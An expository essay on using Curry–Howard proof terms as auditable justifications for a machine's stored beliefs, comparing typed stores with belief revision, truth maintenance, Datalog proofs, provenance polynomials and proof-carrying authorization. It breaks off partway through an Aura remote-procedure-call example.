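# Proof terms as justifications for machine beliefs: what they show an auditor and what they do not

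## What does it mean to store a fact together with its proof?

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition in logic is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is an expression of that type. Such an expression is usually called a proof term. It is a string of symbols, much like a formula in a spreadsheet cell, so a computer can store it, copy it and pass it to another program.

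An ordinary database may record that a patient should avoid ibuprofen but not how anyone reached that conclusion. A system that uses the correspondence can store the proof term with the entry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) does this for mathematics, in a network where each proof is a separate node whose type is the proposition it proves, and *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the correspondence to the step-by-step reasoning of language models. A belief store similarly consists of starting assumptions and the facts derived from them, with a proof term for each derived fact. This is attractive because each derived fact seems to come with its justification, which an auditor (a person or program that examines the store from outside to decide what to trust) can inspect.

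The idea developed over about forty years. Haskell Curry noticed in 1934 that the types of certain basic functions have the same form as the axioms for implication ("if … then"). William Howard extended this correspondence well beyond implication in notes that circulated from 1969 but were not published until 1980. Nicolaas de Bruijn found it independently and built Automath, the first proof checker to implement it. Per Martin-Löf heard about it from Howard at a conference in Buffalo in 1968 and developed it into a full theory of types. Howard recalls their conversation in a letter printed in Wadler's *Propositions as Types*.

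Some doubt that the idea matters as much in practice as its admirers suppose. Paulson (2023), in *Propositions as types*, points out that Automath's users found a literal identification of propositions with types unworkable almost at once, and that the main proof assistants (programs that help people write and check formal proofs) now keep the two apart. Lean, one of the most widely used, has a separate category called Prop for propositions. This objection matters little for belief stores, because they need every proposition to have proof terms but don't need every type to be a proposition, and Lean meets that weaker requirement.

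### Types, terms and contexts

A type is a category of things, such as number or person, and a term is an expression that belongs to one. The notation `t : A` means that the term t has type A. Types rule out nonsensical questions, such as whether the number π is a finite group, because the types don't fit. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, admits to having at first seen types as mere labels, like the stickers on fruit.

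To apply types to logic, we treat "Ana takes warfarin" as a type as well, whose terms are the proofs that she does. Klev explains in *Propositions as Types* that, on this reading, a proposition is true when its type has at least one term and false when it has none. This also applies outside mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) gives Loves(John, Mary) as an example of a proposition that is a type, and Klev allows basic types of human beings or birds.

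Terms need raw material, and the context supplies it. A context, written Γ, is a list of declared names with their types. The full statement of what a term proves is then `Γ ⊢ t : A`, which reads "given the declarations in Γ, the term t has type A". Here is a small context about a patient called Ana and the blood thinner warfarin:

```
ana                  : Person
warfarin, ibuprofen  : Drug

e1 : Takes ana warfarin
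e2 : Thinner warfarin
r1 : for all p and d, Takes p d → Thinner d → BleedRisk p
r2 : for all p, BleedRisk p → Avoid p ibuprofen
```

(Strictly, Γ also declares Person, Drug and the predicates. Takes, for instance, turns a person and a drug into a proposition.) The last four names are premise constants, each with a proposition as its type and no proof behind it. Someone may have entered e1 from a pharmacy record and r1 from a clinical guideline. The arrow means "implies", and a chain of arrows is read from the left. Given a proof that p takes d, and then a proof that d is a thinner, r1 produces a proof that p is at risk of bleeding.

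### What a proof of each kind of statement looks like

Each logical connective has its own way of making terms. In the table below, the symbol λ builds a function. For example, `λh. r2 ana h` takes an input h and returns `r2 ana h`.

| Proposition | A proof term for it | Example built from the context |
|---|---|---|
| A → B ("if A then B") | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B | `λh. r2 ana h` proves BleedRisk ana → Avoid ana ibuprofen |
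| A ∧ B ("A and B") | a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B | `⟨e1, e2⟩` proves Takes ana warfarin ∧ Thinner warfarin |
| A ∨ B ("A or B") | a proof of one side, with a tag for which side | `left e1` proves Takes ana warfarin ∨ Takes ana ibuprofen |
| for all x, B x | a function that turns any x into a proof of B for that x | `λp. λd. λt. λk. r2 p (r1 p d t k)` proves that for all p and d, Takes p d → Thinner d → Avoid p ibuprofen |
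| there is an x such that B x | a pair: a particular object and a proof that B holds of it | `⟨warfarin, ⟨e1, e2⟩⟩` proves that there is a d such that Takes ana d ∧ Thinner d |

The object in the last row, warfarin, is the witness, the particular thing that makes the "there is" statement true. The table has no row for negation because "not A" is the implication from A to a proposition with no proofs.

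Every connective also has a rule for using its proofs. Either part can be taken from a pair, and a function can be applied to an input to get a result. A tagged proof of "A or B" allows reasoning by cases. If C follows from A and also from B, the tag determines which of the two arguments to run.

The row for implication departs furthest from ordinary classical logic, where "if Caesar was a chain-smoker then mice kill cats" counts as true although its halves are unrelated. Paulson, who gives this example, presents the function from proofs of A to proofs of B as the connection that people had looked for between the two halves. That slightly overstates what the function provides. The function `λh. e2` takes a proof that Ana is at risk of bleeding, ignores it and returns the existing proof that warfarin is a thinner, yet it is a valid proof term for BleedRisk ana → Thinner warfarin. The correspondence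 doesn't guarantee a real connection between A and B, but it lets a reader see that the connection is missing here, because h never appears in the body of the function.

### Checking one conclusion step by step

From the context above it follows that Ana should avoid ibuprofen. The proof term is

```
r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)
```

and the thing to check is that its type really is Avoid ana ibuprofen. Two rules do the work, both of which Carneiro (2025) sets out in lecture slides on type theory. The type of a name is whatever Γ declares. And if f has the type "for all x in α, β", and a has type α, then `f a` has type β with a in place of x. Implication is the special case in which β makes no mention of x. Working from the inside of the term outwards:

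```
r1                               : for all p and d, Takes p d → Thinner d → BleedRisk p
r1 ana                           : for all d, Takes ana d → Thinner d → BleedRisk ana
r1 ana warfarin                  : Takes ana warfarin → Thinner warfarin → BleedRisk ana
r1 ana warfarin e1               : Thinner warfarin → BleedRisk ana
r1 ana warfarin e1 e2            : BleedRisk ana
r2 ana                           : BleedRisk ana → Avoid ana ibuprofen
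r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)   : Avoid ana ibuprofen
```

These lines are a derivation in the ordinary logician's sense. The stored term is much shorter because it keeps only the choices of rule, patient, drug and piece of evidence. Everything else follows from those choices and from Γ. In *Type Theory and Rewriting*, Blanqui (2001) translates in the other direction, from derivation to term, for the logic of implication. An appeal to an assumption becomes a variable, a use of "if … then" becomes an application, and a proof of "if … then" becomes a λ.

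Now take a hastier argument. Ana takes warfarin, so she should avoid ibuprofen:

```
r2 ana e1
```

The checker, the small program that decides whether a term has the type claimed for it, rejects this term because the next input to `r2 ana` must have type BleedRisk ana, but e1 has type Takes ana warfarin. The Lean textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* shows a similar, real error message for an attempt to prove that 1 + 1 = 15, giving the type the proof has and the type it should have had. That proposition is false, so no other term will prove it. Ana's conclusion does follow from the premises, but this term has a gap in its derivation. An auditor can therefore tell from a rejection that the term is faulty, but not whether the proposition can be proved.

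### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking Ana's term took six applications of one rule. The shape of the term determined each step, so nobody had to decide what to try next. This makes checking routine and, according to the university lecture *A general introduction to type theory*, lets a machine decide whether something is a proof.

Checking a proof term is routine, but it can be slow. Sometimes the checker has to calculate before it can tell that two types match. For example, to check a proof that both sides of an equation are the same number, it may have to work out both sides, so even a short term can require a long calculation. The correspondence also doesn't guarantee that type checking is decidable. In Martin-Löf's theory, decidability depends on every calculation terminating, and Paulson warns that a looser design can make type checking undecidable.

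Finding a term can be harder than checking one, though for Ana it is easy. The search starts from the goal, Avoid ana ibuprofen. Only r2 ends in a proposition of that form, so the next step is to look for a proof of BleedRisk ana. Only r1 ends in that, so the search turns to finding a drug that Ana takes and that thins the blood. With a finite list of drugs and rules this simple, the search always ends. In richer logics it may not. Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement of predicate logic, whether it has a proof. A program could list all possible terms in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually find a proof if one exists, but nobody can calculate in advance how long to wait before giving up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Martin-Löf distinguished the judgment that a given a has type A, which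 is decidable, from the judgment that A is true, which is undecidable when no term is given.

For an auditor, checking proofs is more valuable than finding them. Howard was less interested in checking. He told Wadler that he didn't reply when de Bruijn sent him material on Automath in the 1970s, because a program for checking existing proofs "did not appear very interesting". He would have liked one that found new proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's checker (called the kernel), quotes what people now call the de Bruijn criterion, which lets a proof assistant search by any means as long as it ends with a term in a small core language. Whoever wants to believe the result can then ignore the search and rely on the checker, even if the term came from a lucky guess, a buggy program or a neural network. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, could measure AI-written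 and human proofs in the same way because both become terms that Lean checks.

The checker can also be small enough for a person to read. Hales puts the core of the proof assistant HOL Light at 430 lines. That core controls how theorems are made and doesn't recheck stored terms, but it illustrates the scale. Lean's checker is bigger, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* encourages readers to write their own and to run several on the same exported proof, so that an error would go unnoticed only if every checker missed it.

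### Detours

One fact can have many proof terms, and some of them go the long way round. Suppose the system had first proved the general point that if Ana is at risk of bleeding she should avoid ibuprofen, and had then applied it:

```
(λh. r2 ana h) (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)
```

This builds a function and immediately uses it up. The detour disappears if the input goes straight into the place that h was holding:

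```
r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)
```

The result is the original term. In general, `(λx. b) a` becomes `b` with `a` in place of `x`. This step is running a function in programming and removing a cut in logic, where a cut is an intermediate claim proved and then used within the same proof. Wadler treats the identity of these two operations as the deepest layer of the correspondence. Repeating the step until no detours remain is called normalisation, and the resulting term is the normal form. The type doesn't change, so a proof of `Avoid ana ibuprofen` remains a proof of it. Here normalisation stops after one step because `r1` and `r2` are premise constants, which have no body to substitute into.

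Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that removing detours from a proof always comes to an end. The result is a normal proof, which has no detours left. Wadler notes that in the logic of "and" and "if … then", every statement in a normal proof is part of an open assumption or of the conclusion.

Simpler needn't mean shorter, however. Take a function that uses its input twice:

```
(λh. ⟨r2 ana h, h⟩) (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)
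```

It proves both that Ana should avoid ibuprofen and that she is at risk of bleeding. Normalisation gives

```
⟨r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2), r1 ana warfarin e1 e2⟩
```

with the argument about warfarin written out twice. In a long proof such copies can pile up, and an intermediate claim that looked like a detour may have been saving a good deal of space.

### The claim in three parts

The statement that proof terms give a machine's beliefs built-in, inspectable justifications runs together three claims that can come apart:

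1. Every derived fact in the store has a proof term.
2. Anyone with the term and its context can check it independently of the system that produced it.
3. The term shows why the fact holds.

The opening claim is a design requirement, which a store meets by rejecting any derived fact that arrives without a term. An auditor can check compliance by inspecting the store. Independent checking relies on the mathematics above and requires Γ to accompany the term, because someone without the declarations of r1 and r2 can't interpret `r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)`.

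No theorem supports the claim about reasons, though it has some merit. If a laboratory result later added the premise constant `e3 : BleedRisk ana` to the store, `r2 ana e3` would prove the same conclusion from different evidence, and a reader could easily see the difference between the two terms. But the practice of machine-checked proof doesn't depend on such differences. *Functional Programming in Lean* says that, with a proof, it matters more that evidence exists than which evidence it is.

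Suppose also that whoever set up the store had replaced the two rules with one, `r0 : for all p, Takes p warfarin → Avoid p ibuprofen`. The conclusion about Ana would then have the proof term `r0 ana e1`. Any checker with the new context would accept this term, although nothing in it refers to bleeding.

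## How can an agent's beliefs be kept as proof terms, and what does this add to older records of reasons?

If the pharmacy record behind `e1` turns out to belong to another patient called Ana, the clinic has to withdraw it, along with whatever followed from it. Belief revision is the study of how an agent should make such changes. Borghuis, Kamareddine and Nederpelt combined it with type theory in *Formalizing Belief Revision in Type Theory* (2002). The philosopher Giuseppe Primiero later drew on some of their ideas in an account of knowledge in which a context grows by successive updates. The mathematics wiki nLab summarises his account.

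### A belief state as a context

A new observation enters the belief store as a new premise constant in Γ. Deriving a fact leaves Γ alone and adds a named proof term to the store:

```
d1 : BleedRisk ana         :=  r1 ana warfarin e1 e2
d2 : Avoid ana ibuprofen   :=  r2 ana d1
```

The proof term is to the right of `:=`. Because `d2` refers to `d1` by name, the store holds the argument about warfarin only once.

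Adding a declaration can't invalidate a term that already checks, because the checker looks up only the names the term uses. Removing one can, with effects that depend on which declaration it is. Primiero distinguishes presuppositions, which a statement needs to make sense, from assumptions, on which a conclusion depends. If the clinic deletes `e1`, the proposition `Takes ana warfarin` still makes sense but no longer has a proof. If someone deletes `warfarin : Drug`, the proposition is no longer well formed, and `e1` must be removed too.

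### How a contradiction exposes suspects

Suppose a laboratory reports that Ana is not at risk of bleeding:

```
e4 : BleedRisk ana → False
```

False is the proposition with no proofs. The checker has no objection to this declaration, because a premise constant can have any proposition as its type. The conflict comes to light only when someone applies `e4` to `d1`, which gives a proof of False. With `d1` written out, the term is

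```
e4 (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2) : False
```

It contains the premise constants `e4`, `r1`, `e1` and `e2`, at least one of which must be wrong. It does not use the rule `r2` or anything else in the store, even if the store holds millions of facts.

Kahle (2002), in *Structured Belief Bases*, worked out a revision procedure along these lines for ordinary propositional logic, without types. A structured belief base is a finite set of pairs. Each pair joins a sentence to a proof of it from other sentences in the base, or to an empty sequence if the agent perceived it directly. No belief may support itself in a circle. When the agent derives a contradiction, revision goes as follows:

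1. Collect the sentences of the base that the derivation used.
2. Choose one to give up. If it has a proof, look inside that proof and choose again, until the choice falls on something perceived.
3. Remove it, then remove every belief whose stored proof used it, and repeat for beliefs that used those.

If the clinic chooses `e1`, then `d1` goes next and `d2` after it.

Logic alone doesn't determine which sentence to remove in step 2. The proof of False shows only that the four premises can't all be true, so Kahle suggests removing the chosen sentence without asserting its negation. The choice to distrust the laboratory, the pharmacy or the guideline depends on facts about those sources that the term doesn't provide. The list of candidates for removal may also be longer than necessary, since a derivation can use sentences that aren't needed to reach the contradiction.

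Kahle's agent revises its beliefs only when it has derived a contradiction, so it can hold both φ and ¬φ indefinitely if it never puts them together. This describes people fairly well, as Kahle intended, but it is a problem for a typed store. In type theory, a proof of False can be used to prove any proposition, so as long as `e4` and its three rivals stay in Γ, the checker would accept a term for the claim that Ana should avoid water. An auditor who relied on the checker's verdict alone would miss the conflicting premises, which appear in the term itself.

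### The standard theory keeps no reasons

Most work on belief revision does not use proofs. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains every logical consequence of its members. To accept a new sentence that conflicts with this set, the agent first gives up the sentence's negation and then adds the sentence.

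Giving up a belief is the hard part, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. AGM's main method starts with all the largest sets of existing beliefs that don't imply the unwanted one, selects some of these sets, and keeps the beliefs common to all the selected sets.

An agent might use this method to give up Takes ana warfarin. Its belief set contains BleedRisk ana as a sentence in its own right, just as it contains the pharmacy record. BleedRisk ana doesn't imply that Ana takes warfarin, so some of the largest subsets include it. If the agent selects only those subsets, it still believes that Ana is at risk after giving up its only reason for thinking so, and the theory allows that selection.

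Haas notes that critics often fault the AGM theory of belief revision for neglecting the structure of justification. Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no theory of belief revision can work if it considers only an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them, because revision also depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. In the alternative that Doyle calls the foundations approach (*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, 1992), an agent holds a belief if and only if the agent has a satisfactory justification for it.

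However, the agent can fix this by keeping only the sentences it started from, called a belief base, and recomputing their consequences after each change. With the base `e1`, `e2`, `r1` and `r2`, giving up `Takes ana warfarin` removes `e1`, and `BleedRisk ana` no longer follows. The agent can therefore drop unsupported beliefs correctly without storing proofs, but stored proofs let it find the derived facts it needs to recheck, and the premises behind a contradiction, without searching everything it believes. Kahle considers this locality the approach's particular technical advantage.

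Type theory can also be used to formalise AGM itself. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2021) formalised the AGM operators in the proof assistant Isabelle. In *ZX-Calculus*, Chen (2026) gives an algorithm for contraction in Martin-Löf's type theory and proves all eight AGM postulates for revision. These proofs are about how beliefs are revised. Chen's system still represents the beliefs themselves as a set of sentences from a finite propositional language, closed under consequence, so an auditor could confirm that the agent followed AGM's rules without knowing why it believed any particular sentence.

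### When a fact has two derivations

Leave the laboratory report aside again, and suppose that the hospital's notes mention an earlier bleed:

```
e5 : PastBleed ana
r3 : for all p, PastBleed p → BleedRisk p
```

The clinic now deletes `e1`. The term stored for `d1` becomes ill-typed because `e1` is an unknown name, and `d2` fails with it. Yet the conclusion still follows, by a different term:

```
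r2 ana (r3 ana e5) : Avoid ana ibuprofen
```

A store that keeps one term per fact, and deletes a fact when its term fails, would lose the warning about ibuprofen for a patient with a history of bleeding. This mistake is easy to build in because a search program normally stops at the first proof it finds, and anyone who cares only whether a proposition has a proof has no reason to keep a second one. Kahle's definition allows two pairs with the same sentence, but step 3, read literally, removes every sentence with a stored proof that used the discarded belief, even if the sentence has another proof that is intact.

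The store could instead search for a new term after every deletion, but a search that runs out of time does not show whether the belief still has support. The store could also save every term it finds and keep a belief as long as one of its terms checks. This can take a lot of space, because one fact may have very many derivations, or infinitely many if detours count.

A revision can also fail because the same proposition can have more than one proof. If the laboratory report is put back in the store, `e4 (r3 ana e5)` proves False without using `e1`, so withdrawing the pharmacy record hasn't restored consistency.

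### Truth maintenance

Artificial intelligence researchers had already dealt with this problem by 1979, in Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system. A statement could have several justifications, each listing the statements it relied on. The statement was "in" as long as at least one of its justifications held, and "out" otherwise. With Ana's data, deleting `e1` would disable the justification from warfarin, but `BleedRisk ana` would stay "in" because of the earlier bleed.

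Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 labelled each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. If the rules count as assumptions too, the labels are

```
BleedRisk ana         : {e1, e2, r1}       {e5, r3}
Avoid ana ibuprofen   : {e1, e2, r1, r2}   {e5, r3, r2}
```

One can see what withdrawing `e1` would do by ignoring the sets that contain it, without deriving anything again. Sets can also record contradictions. Given the laboratory report, `{e1, e2, r1, e4}` and `{e5, r3, e4}` are forbidden combinations. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

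Truth maintenance systems, then, handle retraction better than a typed store with one term per fact, but they don't check the reasoning. They record the justifications that a problem-solving program supplies. If that program supplied "Avoid ana ibuprofen, because Takes ana warfarin", the system would record it, whereas a checker rejects the corresponding term, `r2 ana e1`. Kahle finds the two approaches very close in principle and attributes the difference to purpose, since the designers of truth maintenance systems cared mostly about implementation and speed.

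### Datalog proof trees

Datalog is a language of facts and if-then rules that database programs use to draw conclusions automatically. Ana's rules look like this in it, with `:-` for "if":

```
BleedRisk(p)        :- Takes(p, d), Thinner(d).
Avoid(p, ibuprofen) :- BleedRisk(p).
```

Many Datalog programs can output a proof tree for a conclusion. The conclusion is at the root, facts from the database are at the leaves, and each step between them applies a rule. If the rules and leaves are named, the tree has the same structure as the term `r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)`.

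*A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) turns facts and rules into Lean axioms, a query into a theorem, and the proof tree into a proof term that Lean checks. One example has edges from a to b, from b to c and from b to d. Rule `r1` says that an edge is a path, and rule `r2` says that a path can continue along an edge. For a path from a to c, the search produces `r2 (r1 f1) f2`, where `f1` is the edge from a to b and `f2` is the edge from b to c. A query can also leave a value unspecified. If the query is for a path from b to anywhere, c and d are both correct, and the search returns whichever it finds.

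Shahin's example, as printed, is inconsistent. It declares the relations `edge` and `path` as inductive types with no constructors, which leaves no way to prove either in Lean, and then adds the edges as axioms. Lean lets users derive anything from a proof of such a relation, just as from False. The axiom that an edge runs from a to b therefore makes every proposition provable, including a path from c to d, which Shahin gives as a query that must fail. The search doesn't find this proof because it uses only the listed facts, rules and theorems. Declaring the relations as plain constants would fix the problem. It can't arise in ordinary Datalog, because a program of simple rules can't contradict itself.

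Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, instead use Lean to verify the program that checks their proofs, which are plain data files. They defined the correct conclusions of a Datalog program in two ways, as the smallest set of facts that satisfies the rules and as the set of facts with valid proof trees, and proved in Lean that the definitions agree. They then wrote a checker that visits each node of a tree. A leaf must be in the database or follow from a rule without conditions. For any other node, the checker looks for a rule that yields the node from its children once constants replace the variables. They proved in Lean that the checker accepts exactly the valid trees.

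Storing proofs as trees turned out to be wasteful. If a rule needs two conditions and both rest on the same earlier fact, the tree includes the proof of that fact twice. When this happens at every step, the tree doubles in size each time. The team therefore also allowed proofs to be graphs, in which each fact appears once and points to the facts it came from. A graph can contain circular reasoning, so the checker has to search for cycles. An ordered graph rules out cycles by listing the facts in sequence and letting each one point only to earlier entries.

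They tested the formats on a mid-range laptop with proofs from a Datalog program called Nemo:

| Task | Time for Nemo to derive the facts | Proof trees: size and checking time | Ordered graphs: size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conclusion from a chain of 1,000 links | 59 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s |
| All 5,050 conclusions from a chain of 100 links | under 0.1 s | 53 MB, 2.7 s | 564 KB, 0.1 s |
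| One conclusion from a chain of 20 links, with rules that force repetition | under 0.1 s | 313 MB, 16 s | 12 KB, under 0.1 s |
| 1,000 conclusions from GALEN, a medical ontology | 7.8 s | 8.7 MB, 0.3 s | 4.4 MB, 0.2 s |

For the longest chain, checking was hundreds of times faster than deriving. With the repetitive rules and proof trees, checking was slower, and a conclusion that Nemo derived in less than a tenth of a second took 16 seconds to check. On GALEN, the most realistic task, with more than 1.8 million derived facts, the format hardly mattered because the proofs were shallow. A typed store should therefore name intermediate facts, as with `d1`, instead of writing out their proofs again at every use.

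The proof files used in the tests didn't list the database facts separately, so the checker treated any node without predecessors as a database fact and could have accepted a false premise. An auditor would need to close this gap, and Tantow and colleagues recommend an explicit list of facts for production use. They also point out that their method doesn't check whether a program read its facts and rules correctly from the source files.

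### Provenance as a polynomial

A proof tree records one derivation. Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen showed in 2007 how to condense all the derivations of a fact into one algebraic expression. Each database fact gets a variable. Facts that a derivation uses together are multiplied, and alternative derivations are added. The values can come from any semiring, which is a system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. With `e1`, `e2` and `e5` as the variables, Ana's risk of bleeding has the polynomial

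```
BleedRisk ana  :  e1·e2 + e5
```

and so does the advice to avoid ibuprofen. Now add a rule that flags a patient for whom both conclusions hold. Its polynomial is the product of the two:

```
Flag ana  :  (e1·e2 + e5)²  =  e1²·e2² + 2·e1·e2·e5 + e5²
```

Setting every variable to 1 gives 4, the number of proof trees, since each of the two conclusions can rest on either the warfarin or the earlier bleed. Setting only `e1` to 0 gives 1, so the flag still has one derivation without the pharmacy record. Setting `e5` to 0 as well gives 0, which means the flag has no support.

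De Kleer's labels are a simplified version of this, restricted here to the facts. Ignoring the coefficients and exponents, and dropping any product that contains all the variables of another, leaves `{e1, e2}` and `{e5}`. As a compromise, a typed store could keep one proof term for each minimal set of supporting premises. If the agent then withdraws some premises, any fact that still follows from the rest will still have a term. The number of terms grows exponentially, as de Kleer's labels do, so a large store might use this method only for the facts it is most important to keep.

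A polynomial can't replace the proof terms because it doesn't record how the facts fit together. Multiplication ignores order, and the polynomial leaves out the rules unless they have their own variables. Someone who received only `e1·e2 + e5` would have to find the derivations again before trusting it.

Recursive rules add a further problem, because they can allow infinitely many derivations of the same conclusion. If a bleeding risk in one sibling counts as evidence for the other, Ana's risk supports her brother's, his supports hers, and a derivation can repeat this loop any number of times. Tantow and colleagues note that provenance for Datalog usually involves infinitely many proof trees or a careful selection from them. A single proof term is always finite, but it records only one way to reach the conclusion.

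### What types add and what they cost

If an agent needs only simple rules and conclusions about named individuals, Datalog with a verified checker provides derivations an auditor can inspect. Types are worth adding when the beliefs are more complicated.

A store can derive general rules as well as facts, such as the rule that anyone who takes a blood thinner should avoid ibuprofen. A Datalog proof tree can't end in a general rule, because its root has to be a fact about particular things. The rule's proof term uses `r1` and `r2` but no patient records, so it stays valid after any correction at the pharmacy but fails if the clinic withdraws either guideline.

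A proof term can also record reasoning under an assumption. For example, `λh. r2 ana h` proves that Ana should avoid ibuprofen if she is at risk. De Kleer's system can treat the risk as an assumption and label the advice as depending on it. In a typed store, the conditional is itself a fact, and other terms can take its proof as an input.

A single checker also works for very different kinds of reasoning. Shahin's examples include deciding whether two rectangles overlap, which involves integer inequalities, and finding the derivative of cos x + sin x. For the derivative, the search uses theorems from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, as if they were Datalog rules, and finds both the answer, −sin x + cos x, and its proof. Tantow and colleagues' checker accepts any basic Datalog program, but they leave extensions such as negation, datatypes and sums over many facts to future work.

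The extra expressive power limits automation. On finite data, Datalog can derive every consequence of its rules in time polynomial in the number of facts. Shahin's version doesn't attempt this, because Lean's types can be infinite, and instead searches for a proof of one goal at a time. Its default search depth is six, so it may fail to prove a fact that needs a deeper search.

Losing defaults is more serious. A doctor may prescribe the standard dose unless there is a record of kidney disease. Doyle's system could express this with a justification that held only while another statement was not believed, so a new record of kidney disease would make the system withdraw the dose. A proof term can't work this way, because adding a premise never invalidates it. Chen warns that adding rules of this kind directly to type theory would destroy normalisation and consistency, and instead represents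 the loss of knowledge over time in the semantics. Primiero (2012), in *A Contextual Type Theory with Judgemental Modalities for Reasoning from Open Assumptions*, extends contexts with operators for assumptions that later information may refute. The logic in *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) gives each belief a term that suggests how the belief follows after a revision.

An ordinary typed store can partly handle a default by adding it as an explicit premise, `c1 : KidneyDisease ana → False`. When a record of the disease arrives, applying `c1` to it proves False, and the agent withdraws `c1` together with the dose. This makes the assumption visible to an auditor, but somebody has to look for the contradiction and know that `c1` was the weaker premise.

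### Memory for AI agents

Designers of AI agents have recently returned to these problems because an agent built on a language model may store a conclusion and act on it long after its basis has changed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats each stored memory as evidence whose sources, updates and later influence should stay open to inspection. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) deals with memories derived from others that have since changed, and it cites Doyle, de Kleer and Green.

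*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes an agent that, on reaching each verdict, records what the verdict rests on and consults this record later. In the main experiment it was nearly as safe as an agent that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer verification calls. The result holds only to the extent that the agent records its reasons. A typed store has an advantage here because a proof term that leaves out a premise it needs won't check, whereas an omission from an ordinary list of reasons may go unnoticed until the missing premise fails.

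Several other systems describe their memories as typed, but in a weaker sense. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) separates facts tied to a source from the agent's own revisable inferences "by type discipline rather than by policy", so that a mistaken inference can't corrupt the source material. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) uses types to record where a memory came from and whether it has the authority of a fact. It reports consistent gains on two tests of long-term memory, LoCoMo and BEAM-100K, but leaves complex reasoning across several claims to the language model. Classifying memories by origin and role in this way can stop an agent from mistaking a guess for a record, but can't establish that the guess follows from the records.

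*HERMES* (2025), an agent for mathematical reasoning, comes closer to the belief store described here. It translates steps of a language model's argument into Lean, tries to prove or refute each one, and saves the validated steps in a database. For a new step, it retrieves the most similar saved ones and adds them to the Lean statement as hypotheses. The resulting proof is a function from proofs of the earlier steps to a proof of the new one. If the store also keeps proof terms for the earlier steps, applying the function to them gives a term that depends only on the original premises. Without those terms, an auditor can check that the new step follows from the earlier ones but must trust that the earlier ones were proved.

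## What can an auditor compute from a proof term?

An auditor who has a proof term, the terms it refers to by name and their context can carry out four operations:

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checking | the term, its claimed type and the context | yes or no | whether this term derives the conclusion from the context |
| Listing premises | the term and every term it names | the premise constants it uses | that these premises are enough for the conclusion |
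| Tracing a rule | an unwelcome conclusion, or a suspect rule | the rules behind the conclusion, or the conclusions that used the rule | where an error may have entered and how far it may have spread |
| Normalising | the term | the same proof without detours | which premises remain once the detours are gone |

*Evidence-based Audit* (Vaughan, Jia and colleagues, 2008) presents a design for a system that logs proof terms so that auditors can do this. The logged facts are about permissions, such as whether Bob may open a certain file.

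### A log made of proofs

An ordinary access log might contain the line "14:02, Bob, diary.txt, allowed", which records the decision but not the reason. Proof-carrying authorization, which Andrew Appel and Edward Felten proposed in 1999, requires anyone requesting access to supply the reason as a proof that the policy permits it. The system only has to check the proof. Vaughan and colleagues add that the system should then keep it. They developed this idea for Aura, a programming language that Jia, Vaughan and colleagues describe in *AURA* (2008).

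In their design, a kernel stands between an untrusted application and a resource such as a file system. (This kernel is a gatekeeper, unlike Lean's kernel, which is a checker.) To perform an operation, the application must give the kernel an input and a proof that the kernel permits the operation on that input. The kernel then

1. adds the proof to the log,
2. performs the operation,
3. signs a statement that it performed the operation with this input and this result, and
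4. logs the signed statement and returns it with the result, as a receipt.

A type checker checks that the proof has the right type, either in advance, by checking the application's code, or at each call. The application has to search for the proof, however complicated the policy is, and the kernel never does, so a bug in the search can cause a refusal but not an unauthorised access. If the system allows something the institution didn't want, the fault is in the rules or in the small amount of trusted code.

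### Recording who said what

The premise constants in Ana's store are plain propositions. Aura can also attribute a proposition to a principal, a person or program that makes requests and signs statements. The proposition `A says P` means that principal A affirms P. One proof of it is a signed assertion, `sign(A, P)`, which has type `A says P` and needs no further support. In practice, the assertion could be a digital signature made with A's private key.

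`A says P` doesn't imply P. A principal can sign anything, even False, and Jia and colleagues point out that this does little harm beyond making that principal's own assertions inconsistent. This is an improvement on the store described earlier, where the laboratory's report `e4` contradicted the fact `d1` and so made every proposition provable. Suppose the store had recorded the report as the laboratory's statement:

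```
e4 : Lab says (BleedRisk ana → False)
```

Combining it with `d1` now proves only `Lab says False`. This implies that the laboratory says everything, but it implies nothing about what Ana should avoid.

But the clinic presumably wants to act on laboratory reports, so it needs a rule for when to accept them. Aura can express such rules precisely. The rule `B says (for all x, A says Good x → Good x)` means that B accepts A's word about which strings of text are good, but not about anything else. If the clinic had a rule accepting the laboratory's word on bleeding risk, the contradiction would return, and the proof of False would contain that rule.

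Aura's proofs use two more pieces of notation. If p proves P, then `return@[K] p` proves `K says P`. The term `bind z = s in t` lets t use the content of K's statement s under the name z, as long as t also proves something of the form `K says …`.

### Re-checking a request

Vaughan and colleagues illustrate this with a remote procedure call, a request for another computer to run a procedure. The input is a string, and the policy lets any principal make the call after signing the string. The kernel, whose name as a principal is K, signs this rule:

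```
rpc = sign(K, for all x and A, A says ReqRPC x → OkToRPC x)
```

If A wants to make a call with the input "hi", the application submits

```
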